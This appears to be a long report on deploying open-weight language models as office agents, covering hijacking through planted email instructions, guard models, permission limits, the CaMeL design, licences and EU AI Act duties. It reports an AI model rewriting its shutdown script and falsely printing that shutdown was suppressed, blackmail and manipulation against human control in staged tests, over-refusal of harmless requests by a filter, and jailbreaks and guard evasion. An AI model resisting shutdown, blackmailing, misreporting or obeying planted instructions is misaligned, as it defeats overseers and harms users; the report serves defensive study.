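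Neither tamper-resistant training nor filtering prevents hijacking. An outsider who plants an instruction in an email does not need to change the weights, so making the model's behaviour harder to change would not help if the model already follows planted instructions. Filtering does not help because forwarding a mailbox takes no rare knowledge, and the assistant must know how to forward mail to do its ordinary work. In principle, a developer could first train the model to ignore planted instructions and then make that training durable, but the studies of tamper resistance above tested only refusals and hazardous knowledge.

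The same applies to careless actions. Removing documents about pathogens from an assistant's training data would not stop it from overlooking a time zone and booking the wrong hour. Even some deliberate misuse requires no hazardous knowledge. For example, an employee who asks for a colleague's medical appointments needs only an assistant that can read the calendar.

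## Protections outside the weights

A company that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't get the protections of the developer's hosted service, such as message screening, misuse monitoring and account closures. It has to replace the ones it needs. DeepSeek's filters, for example, run only on DeepSeek's own servers, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### What the provider's guardrails were worth

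Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the open-weight model that DeepSeek released in August 2026. DeepSeek commissioned the work for a fee fixed in advance, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of capability, 13 of behaviour and 7 of resistance to attack. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without added guardrails.

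*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the model works in an environment containing a script that switches it off once its task is done. The model rewrote such scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In one run, it changed the script to print that the shutdown had been suppressed, then carried on working. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group had already found in October that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software.

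The two percentages are rough guides at best. Faisal notes that the public summary omits the number of cases. With 25 cases in each condition, the difference would be ten rewrites against three, which could just about be due to chance, but with 250 cases in each, chance could not explain the difference. In 80% of the unguarded runs, the model also showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, so Concordia AI advises caution with these results.

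Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's replies lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the kind of risk. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain for biological risks. Concordia AI found that, with guardrails on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but a company that downloads the weights cannot count on that result.

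*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Ajay Agarwal, 2026), a much smaller study from Anzen Research, compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with the official weights on another company's servers. It suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret.

| Test | Moonshot's service: filter on, reasoning on | Other host: no filter, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22% to 26% |
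| Honesty under pressure (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Attempts to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Harmful requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |

The blackmail figures come from 100 runs in each set-up, enough to rule out chance as the main cause of the difference. But both the filter and the reasoning mode changed between the two columns, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Changing the reasoning mode alone can have a large effect, as it did for Scale AI's Nemotron model. A filter has no obvious way to make a model more truthful, so reasoning probably explains much of the gap in honesty, unless blocked replies were counted as honest.

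The audit was also one person's work. It used single messages without tools, and its inventory of runs lists other refusal figures. Differences between models were larger than the difference between hosts. In the same blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used blackmail, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used it in 98% of runs.

Ajay Agarwal attributes the 70% refusal figure to Moonshot's strict filter, which returned empty replies to most of the harmless requests in the test. A company that hosts K3 itself avoids those false refusals and can set its own threshold, but it also loses the filter's extra refusals of harmful requests.

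Providers monitor accounts as well as individual messages. During the audit, OpenAI revoked Ajay Agarwal's API key for prohibited biological use after he sent its models questions from a biology benchmark. His work was legitimate, so this was a false alarm too. But when a company runs a model on its own servers, nobody will notice a suspicious pattern of requests unless the company keeps logs and assigns someone to read them.

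### A guard model that reads the company's rules

The usual replacement for a provider's filter is a guard model. Many guard models are trained to detect a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that instead take the rules as input each time they run. The company deploying the assistant supplies a written policy and a piece of text, such as an employee's request or the assistant's reply. The guard model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label and its reasoning.

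An office policy might forbid the assistant from giving one employee another's medical or leave records. If the company later decides that managers may see leave dates, it can edit a sentence in the policy instead of retraining a model. The guard model only labels text, so the harness has to do any blocking.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results for several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every label is right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. Under this measure, a model that gets each of five labels right 86% of the time, with independent errors, would be correct on only 47% of texts. *SafePyramid* (2026), an outside benchmark, points to the same difficulty, reporting large gains for gpt-oss-safeguard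 when it receives the relevant rules already sorted instead of a full policy. A company may therefore do better with several short checks than with one long rulebook.

On two public sets of messages, the larger guard model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of violations caught. If both were 83%, about one alarm in six would be false and the guard would miss about one violation in six. F1 alone is not enough to calculate how many harmless texts a guard would block, because that also depends on how common violations are.

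OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning about every message takes time and computing power. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower reasoning model will examine. Sometimes the reasoning model runs alongside the conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in. This works for a chat, because a late verdict can still end the conversation, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that uses tools, which may already have sent an email by the time the verdict arrives.

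A guard model also has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions for it. In a test where a user's message tries to override a rule in the system message, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b followed the rule in only 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers this less important because end users are not supposed to interact with the guard directly. But if a company uses the guard to screen incoming mail, an outsider's email can still reach it.

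### A guard model that reads the whole run

A guard that checks one message at a time can miss harm that only appears across several steps. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a family of small guard models, from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, that judge an agent's entire run. The guard receives the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and every tool call and result, then writes an analysis followed by a verdict. A run counts as unsafe if any step was unsafe. If the agent encountered a planted instruction and ignored it, the run counts as safe.

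The laboratory tested its guards on ATBench, a set of 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories that average nine turns. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B | 80% | about 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4B, unified version | 76% | about 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | about 23% |
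| Llama Guard 4 | 31% | about 17% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 0.4% | under 1% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3-Guard are designed for conversation and miss most of what goes wrong in these runs. AgentDoG comes close to much larger closed models on ATBench, but it has an advantage because the same laboratory built the benchmark and a similar pipeline produced AgentDoG's training data. On R-Judge, an older benchmark from outside that laboratory, the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG was right 92% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.4.

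False alarms would be the main problem in an office. If five in every thousand runs were unsafe, the first version of AgentDoG would catch four of them and flag about 350 harmless runs, at the rates in the table. The unified version, which was also trained to diagnose failures, would flag about 190 harmless runs. There should be fewer false alarms in practice, because many of ATBench's safe runs contain an attack that the agent handled correctly, whereas most office work contains nothing suspicious. But a company needs to know the false-alarm rate on its own harmless runs before it lets a guard block anything.

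Another version of the guard identifies where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. With 4 billion parameters, it correctly identified the source in 75% of unsafe runs and the kind of harm in 63%, but how the agent failed in only 27.5%. An engineer might learn that the risk came from an email but not which step the agent got wrong.

The laboratory also placed the guard in a running OpenClaw assistant built on GLM-5.1. The guard checked the trajectory once, just before the final reply. The table shows how many unsafe replies got through.

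| Test | No guard | Llama Guard 3 | AgentDoG 1.5, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful financial actions (ClawSafety) | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Leaks of hidden prompts and settings (AgentHazard) | 109 of 260 | 109 of 260 | 70 of 260 |
| Leaks of private content and unsafe drafts (CIK-Bench) | 33 of 35 | 14 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of unsafe runs on ATBench and blocked nothing on the second test, but it did as well as AgentDoG on the third. A guard's performance on one kind of harm is evidently a weak predictor of its performance on another. These tests contained only attacks, so they did not measure how often the guard withheld a harmless reply.

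The guard writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. The laboratory stresses that the first token arrives in under a second, but at the published speeds and output lengths, the 4-billion-parameter version takes about 8 to 10 seconds to reach a verdict, while Llama Guard 3 takes about a tenth of a second. Checking after each of nine steps could add more than a minute, which is partly why the laboratory checks only once.

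A single check at the end comes too late to stop many actions. By the time the assistant from the first section reports that the meeting is on Wednesday, the invitations have already gone out. The laboratory therefore kept only cases where blocking the reply could still prevent harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* recommends adding permission limits, human approval and checks on selected tool calls.

Guards that judge single actions can stop them in time, but have less information to judge by. *OSGuard* (2026) tests how well guard models sort the actions of computer-operating agents into allowed, unrelated to the task, and unsafe. The most balanced guard had an F1 score of 0.76 on unsafe actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, labeled 60.2% of actions correctly. GPT-5.1 caught many unsafe actions but missed many unrelated ones, which may be the first sign of hijacking.

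The timing of a check also affects false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards on agents that control a body, such as a robot. Llama Guard wrongly stopped 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked at the perception stage and 18.4% at the planning stage. Without a guard, the agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks. It completed 59.2% with Llama Guard at the perception stage and 45.2% with another guard that raised false alarms on 26.8% of tasks. The slowest guard made the agent take about twenty times as long.

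### Permissions, isolation and approval

In the shutdown test, the model could rewrite the script only because it had permission to change the file. Removing that permission is simpler than building a better guard. If a different account owns the script and the operating system enforces that, the model's attempts to rewrite it will fail, however often it tries. This limit does not depend on what the model has learned, so it still holds after someone fine-tunes the model or removes its refusals.

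Likewise, if the calendar tool returns only "free" or "busy" for other people's time, the assistant cannot reveal a colleague's medical appointments, however an employee words the request. A company can also give the assistant access to one mailbox instead of the whole mail server, and let it draft messages to outside addresses but not send them. Ordinary code in the harness can check every recipient against a list before it carries out a call.

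These limits cover only what someone thought to restrict. An assistant that cannot forward mail might still paste an email's text into a calendar invitation and send it to an outsider. The harness therefore has to apply the same recipient rule to every tool that can send text outside the company. A tight limit also makes the assistant less useful, because if it sees only "free" or "busy", it cannot tell whether a busy slot is a coffee that could be moved or a job interview.

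Isolation limits the damage when a tool does more than its designers intended. A company can run the agent in a separate virtual machine that holds no passwords, contains copies of files instead of the originals, and connects only to a short list of addresses. An agent that finds a manager's password in an old email can't use it without access to a login page. But the isolating software can also have flaws, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped containment.

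The harness can pause and ask a person before actions that are part of the job but hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a folder. The approval request should show the recipient, amount or file list from the tool call, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary. The approval also has to come from outside the model, which could otherwise fill in an approval field itself.

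Each approval request takes some of the user's attention, so an employee who confirms forty calendar changes a day will soon confirm them without reading, and may then approve an incorrect payment. It makes more sense to let the assistant carry out and log reversible actions without asking, and to require approval only for the few actions that can't be undone.

### Separating instructions from data

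Permission limits fix in advance what an agent may ever do. Sometimes the right limit depends on the request. The assistant should be able to email Priya when the employee asks for it, but not when a line in someone else's message does. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, propose a system called CaMeL that enforces this distinction in ordinary software. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the time Priya proposed and send her a confirmation:

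1. One language model sees the employee's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: search for Priya's email, extract the proposed time, send Priya a confirmation.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the time from the email, a second language model reads the text and returns that value. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the company's security policies.

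If the email also orders the assistant to forward the mailbox, then even if it completely controls the second model's output, that model can only return a wrong value. It cannot add a forwarding step, because the program was complete before the second model read the email. The policies also cover values. One might forbid sending a document's contents to anyone who doesn't already have access to it, even if the attacker changes an address that the program looks up.

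CaMeL therefore guarantees limits on which actions the program can take and where data can flow. This guarantee depends on a correct interpreter, complete policies and an honest request from the employee. It does not cover whether the data is true, so a planted email can still supply a false meeting time or account number, and a summary of a misleading message may mislead. CaMeL also does not stop an employee who wants to do harm, unless a policy forbids the action.

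In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an undefended system completed 84%. That difference is an average on one benchmark, and the design suits some tasks poorly. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email says, the first model cannot write the program without reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and under a strict policy the system will often have to ask the user for permission.

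Meta SecAlign is trained to resist hijacking, and its low attack success rates on the same benchmark apply only to the attacks tested. A new attack may succeed more often. CaMeL's restrictions, by contrast, do not depend on how persuasive the planted text is. A company can benefit from using both, since a model trained against hijacking is also less likely to return a false value.

### When two layers fail together

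Companies often combine a trained model, a guard and a permission limit, expecting each layer to catch what the others miss. For two layers, the share of attacks that get through is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(guard fails, given that the model has failed)

Suppose the model follows 10% of planted instructions and the guard model misses 20% of attacks. Only 2% of attacks get past both if the guard also misses 20% of the attacks that fool the model. Often it will miss more of these, because an instruction disguised well enough to fool one language model may fool another.

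Take 1,000 attacks, of which 900 are crude and 100 well disguised:

| Attacks | Model fails | Guard misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 crude | 30 | 120 | 4 |
| 100 disguised | 70 | 80 | 56 |
| All 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 60 (6%) |

Within each row, the two layers fail independently. For example, the guard misses 120 of the 900 crude attacks, or 13%, so it also misses 13% of the 30 crude attacks on which the model fails, or 4. The overall failure rates are still 10% and 20%, but 6% of attacks get through both layers, three times the 2% found by multiplying those rates. An attacker who learns which kind works will send only disguised attacks, and 56% of those succeed. If only the two overall rates are known, the share of attacks that get through both layers could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

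In OpenAI's experiment with paid human attackers, a second copy of the trained GPT-5-Mini checked each response, but the attackers still succeeded about 60% as often as they did without the check. They could revise their attempts against both the model and the checker, and two copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses.

A guard built from the same base model as the agent may share the agent's weaknesses. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard is a fine-tuned gpt-oss, and the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG is a fine-tuned Qwen3.5. Chang and colleagues found that jailbreaks depend heavily on a model's individual pretraining run, which is a reason to choose a guard from a different family, although they did not test guards. A recipient list in the harness has even less in common with the agent's model. It fails when an administrator enters the wrong address or forgets a tool, and a cleverly worded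 email does not make either mistake more likely.

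## What release documents, licences and law commit anyone to

Release documents for open-weight models mainly report test results. They contain few promises about how a model will behave, and the licences usually exclude any such promise. If a developer writes that its model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests, the sentence stays true even if the model complies with the same requests next week. A promise would cover that later behaviour and give a company running an agent on the model a remedy if the model fell short.

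### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines' internal tests of its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small covered hazardous knowledge and the ability to use it, harmful requests in conversation and with tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling.

| Outside tester | What it tested |
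|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse that breaks the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested |

Across these areas, the testers either found no ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models, or found safeguards that were not meaningfully weaker than those of such models. The standard for safeguards is low, because a model that refused only 45% of harmful requests worded as tool operations would match gpt-oss-20b. Thinking Machines' account gives no scores and does not list hijacking among the areas tested, so a company whose assistant reads outside email learns little about one of its main risks.

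For the third kind of test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and tested them on weapons knowledge and hacking. The variants gave no new help compared with existing open-weight models. The company states that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight release, so its argument for publishing does not depend on refusals. It also gives customers no assurance that the refusals will last.

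Thinking Machines proposes moving to open weights in stages, such as API access for a few users, monitored access for everyone and fine-tuning on the developer's own servers. The company sells such fine-tuning, so it has an interest in that stage. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, so outsiders have no rule to hold it to.

### Meta's narrower threat model

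Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though Meta did not test an altered model. Meta compared Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. In the hacking tests, a model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Test | CWM | The other three models |
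|---|---|---|
| Hacking competition challenges solved, out of 40 | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Practice machines fully broken into, out of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Private exploit challenges solved, out of 12 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 23.8% | 25.7% to 40.7% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 12.5% to 25.0% |

CWM never outscored the best of the other models, and Meta concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. Human experts scored 22% on the virology test, so a model that doesn't outscore its competitors can still contain a lot of virology knowledge.

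Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is weak because a malicious user can download a copy that someone else has altered.

The omission probably matters more for hacking than for biology. In some hacking challenges, Meta noticed that models, particularly gpt-oss-120b, described the steps without carrying them out, which it thinks may be an effect of safety tuning. Refusals were rare in the biology tests, so removing them would have changed those scores little, although extra training on hazardous material might have raised them. Meta also tested the other three models unaltered, so altering all four could have made CWM look better or worse by comparison. Meta plans to include malicious fine-tuning in future assessments.

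For a company choosing a model, the most useful part of Meta's assessment may be its honesty test, which used 1,000 scenarios to pressure the model to contradict what it knows. With its reasoning hidden, CWM was honest or evasive in 44.8% of the cases in which Meta could establish what it knew, compared with 87.3% for gpt-oss-120b. A system prompt that made CWM reason through the conflict raised its score by about 12 points, though Meta did not check how the prompt affected its other abilities. The low score did not prevent the release, because Meta's limits concern catastrophic risks.

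### Added risk to society and risk to one company

Thinking Machines and Meta both ask how much a release adds to the danger society already faces from models that anyone can download. If a developer published a model as capable as Kimi K2.5 and as easy to hijack, criminals would gain almost nothing, and the developer could truthfully report no added risk. But a company that built its first assistant on that model would take on the whole risk of hijacking.

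Conversely, a model that gives strangers new help with biological weapons may greatly increase the risk to society and still be a reliable calendar assistant. A company therefore can't use a developer's finding of no added risk as evidence about its own agent, however good the developer's tests were.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 turns the comparison with other models into a release rule. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will approve its hosted service and the downloadable weights separately. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers that DeepSeek applies in each area of risk.

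| Tier | Compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Analysis of how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines, strict protective measures and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | The analysis leaves a sufficient safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee approves |

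The committee has at least seven members, from management, security, legal, policy and other teams. It may invite outside experts, but Yicai Global does not mention any outsider with a vote.

Two Chinese-language reports differ on which models DeepSeek will test without the filters of its hosted service. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that every model intended for open release will go through such tests. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists them as a condition for L2, alongside considering a staged release. Either way, the tests give DeepSeek evidence about something closer to what a downloader receives. Filters made a large difference in Concordia AI's shutdown test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, switching off a filter leaves the model's refusals in place, and neither report mentions a test of a helpful-only variant.

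The L1 limit also rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model, so a model that needs committee approval this year might not need it next year. OpenAI warned about this gradual increase in its study of gpt-oss. According to 程, DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as the amount it adds. That record could reveal such a trend.

DeepSeek intends to publish a model card with every release. The card would confirm the assessment, name the areas covered, summarise the results and give reasons for the decision. An outsider could check whether the card exists and what it contains, but not whether the internally recorded safety margin was adequate. The policy is an internal framework, and 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

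程 also reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms in the policy. But DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which contains no limits on use. Limits would have to come from a different licence or separate terms, which might not bind someone who received the weights under the MIT licence alone.

### What the licences exclude

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The developer provides the material "as is" and "without warranty of any kind", including warranties of merchantability (roughly, fitness for ordinary use) and fitness for a particular purpose. The developer also accepts no liability for damages, whether a claim is based on contract, tort (the law of civil wrongs) or anything else. If the office assistant forwards a mailbox to a stranger,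 the licence gives the company no claim against the model's developer.

Apache 2.0, the licence for gpt-oss, has similar but more detailed exclusions. Section 7 makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness" of using the work. Section 8 excludes a contributor's liability for damages unless the contributor has agreed to it in writing or the law requires it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Section 9 lets anyone who passes the work on sell a warranty or an indemnity (a promise to cover someone's losses), but only on their own behalf.

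Custom licences can put the company in a worse position. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, users accept the model and its outputs "as is" and must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. If a client whose email leaked sued Meta, the company that ran the assistant might have to pay.

Other custom terms restrict what people do with a model. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, a summary written by a language model and not checked by a person, describes an agreement that forbids uses such as automated decisions affecting someone's legal rights. According to the summary, users must impose the same limits on anyone they pass the model to, and DeepSeek may cut off violators remotely. However, DeepSeek has no obvious way to cut off a copy on someone else's disconnected server. Such terms may give the developer a legal claim against a user, but they do not make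 the model refuse a forbidden use.

A licence that excludes liability cannot override every law. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024, which is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, and a contract cannot remove its liability to an injured person. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but it would not cover a company's loss of business after a leak.

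### What a paid offering adds

IBM publishes its Granite models under Apache 2.0 and sells access to them on its watsonx.ai platform. When it released Granite 4.0 in October 2025, IBM offered watsonx.ai customers an uncapped indemnity against third-party intellectual property claims over content the models generate. If a publisher sues a customer because a Granite model reproduced the publisher's text, IBM may have to cover the cost.

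That is a real promise, but it covers copyright claims, not the risks in the earlier sections, such as an assistant obeying a planted instruction, booking the wrong hour or disclosing medical appointments. The indemnity also depends on using IBM's platform. A company that downloads the same weights and runs them itself has only the Apache licence, unless it has signed another agreement. Before fine-tuning a model that comes with an indemnity, a company should find out whether the altered version still qualifies.

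IBM also announced that Granite had received certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks whether an organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a process for correcting problems. Certification is evidence that IBM develops its models in an organised way. The standard sets no minimum refusal rate or maximum attack success rate, so a certified developer can publish a model that attackers often hijack. IBM's certificate also doesn't cover how customers connect the model to their mailboxes.

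### Model developers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that no licence can remove. Under the Act, a provider is a developer that offers a model or AI system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, as the leading open-weight models can.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text of the Act with the amendments marked. Under Articles 53 and 55, a model provider's duties depend on the licence and on whether the model poses systemic risk.

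| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

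The open-source exemption frees a developer from having to explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, which is the duty that would help an agent builder most. To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*, charging for commercial use disqualifies a model. Kimi K3 may therefore not qualify, because its licence provides for a separate agreement with larger companies.

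The exemption never applies to a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

By this estimate, a model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token passes the limit after about 33 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit.

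Developers may follow a voluntary code to show how they meet these duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing the code therefore does not prove that a developer's model meets the law, and it is even weaker evidence that an agent built on that model is safe.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The later deadline covers Llama 3.1 but not gpt-oss, which came out three days after the cutoff. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and restrict access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests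 for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), companies that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if they think the model's provider has neglected its duties on documentation, copyright or security. A complaint may lead to an investigation or a fine, but it will not compensate the company for a leaked mailbox.

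### When changing a model makes a company a provider

A company that fine-tunes a model rarely becomes the provider of a new one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that happens only when the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a company would have to train it on about 5 trillion more. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 5,000 office records of 2,000 tokens each would use 30 million tokens, about 1/170,000 of that amount.

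Developers do not always disclose how much computing they used. For such cases, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes fallback limits of a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the lower limit still corresponds to about 700 billion tokens. A company that exceeds the limit must document only its own changes, unless the resulting model has systemic risk.

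Compute is a poor measure of lost safety, because fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can stay far below the compute limit. The limit is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission might therefore treat a dangerous change differently from others below the limit, but nobody can rely on that in advance.

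The rules for AI systems are separate from those for models. A company that builds an assistant on downloaded weights and puts it into service under its own name is the provider of that system, while DeepSeek or OpenAI remains the provider of the model. Whether the heaviest duties apply depends on the assistant's purpose. An assistant that filters job applications is usually high-risk, while one that books meetings normally isn't. A company that buys a finished assistant and repurposes it to filter applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

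The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed what suppliers owe in such cases. The assistant's original provider must give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on the information and help it will give, and an open-source licence does not exempt general-purpose models from this rule. A company that has only downloaded the weights will have no such agreement and will need to ask for one.

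### Dates and refusal training after the 2026 amendments

The law amending the EU AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, so older compliance calendars give the wrong dates for those duties.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against model providers, and most transparency duties |
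| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The new bans come close to making refusal a legal requirement. They cover a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. In a recital, which guides interpretation but imposes no duty of its own, the European Parliament and Council list refusal training as one possible measure, along with filters, data cleaning and limits on use. They also ask for measures that demonstrably prevent the material or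 sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a provider would need test results as well as a statement that it trained the model to refuse.

How this applies to altered open-weight models is uncertain. The law does not define a "significant" modification, so fine-tuning that removes refusals might or might not count as one. The recital makes allowance for open-source releases in how a provider should respond to reported misuse. These bans have little bearing on an assistant that only handles text and calendars, but they could cover one with an image-editing tool.

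### What the company that uses the agent has to do

Some duties already apply to the office assistant. The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level of it. If the assistant deals directly with clients, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that built its own assistant has this duty because it is the provider as well as the deployer.

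From December 2027, a deployer of a stand-alone high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. The deployer must also tell employees before using such a system at work. These duties do not apply to a hiring assistant already in use by then unless its design later changes significantly or a public authority uses it. The amending law does not specify whether replacing one open-weight model with another counts as a significant change.

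Data protection law applies whether or not an assistant is high-risk. If a planted instruction makes the assistant forward personal data to a stranger, the company that decided to give it access to the mailbox must account for how it protected that data. The refusal rate the developer reported may help explain why the company chose the model, but the authorities can also ask why the mail tool could send messages to an unknown address.

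## What a test result lets a company claim about its own agent

A company that has to account for its agent to a client or a regulator will usually point to test results. Suppose it plants malicious instructions in its office assistant's mail in 300 separate tests, and the assistant follows none of them. The attack success rate in the tests is zero, but the rate in daily use could be higher.

### What 300 tests without a failure rule out

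If each attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, that chance is about 4.9%. A true rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean result less than one time in twenty, so 1% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For any number of clean tests,

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

At a rate of 1%, about 10 of 1,000 similar attacks would succeed. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests without a successful attack can't establish that. If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

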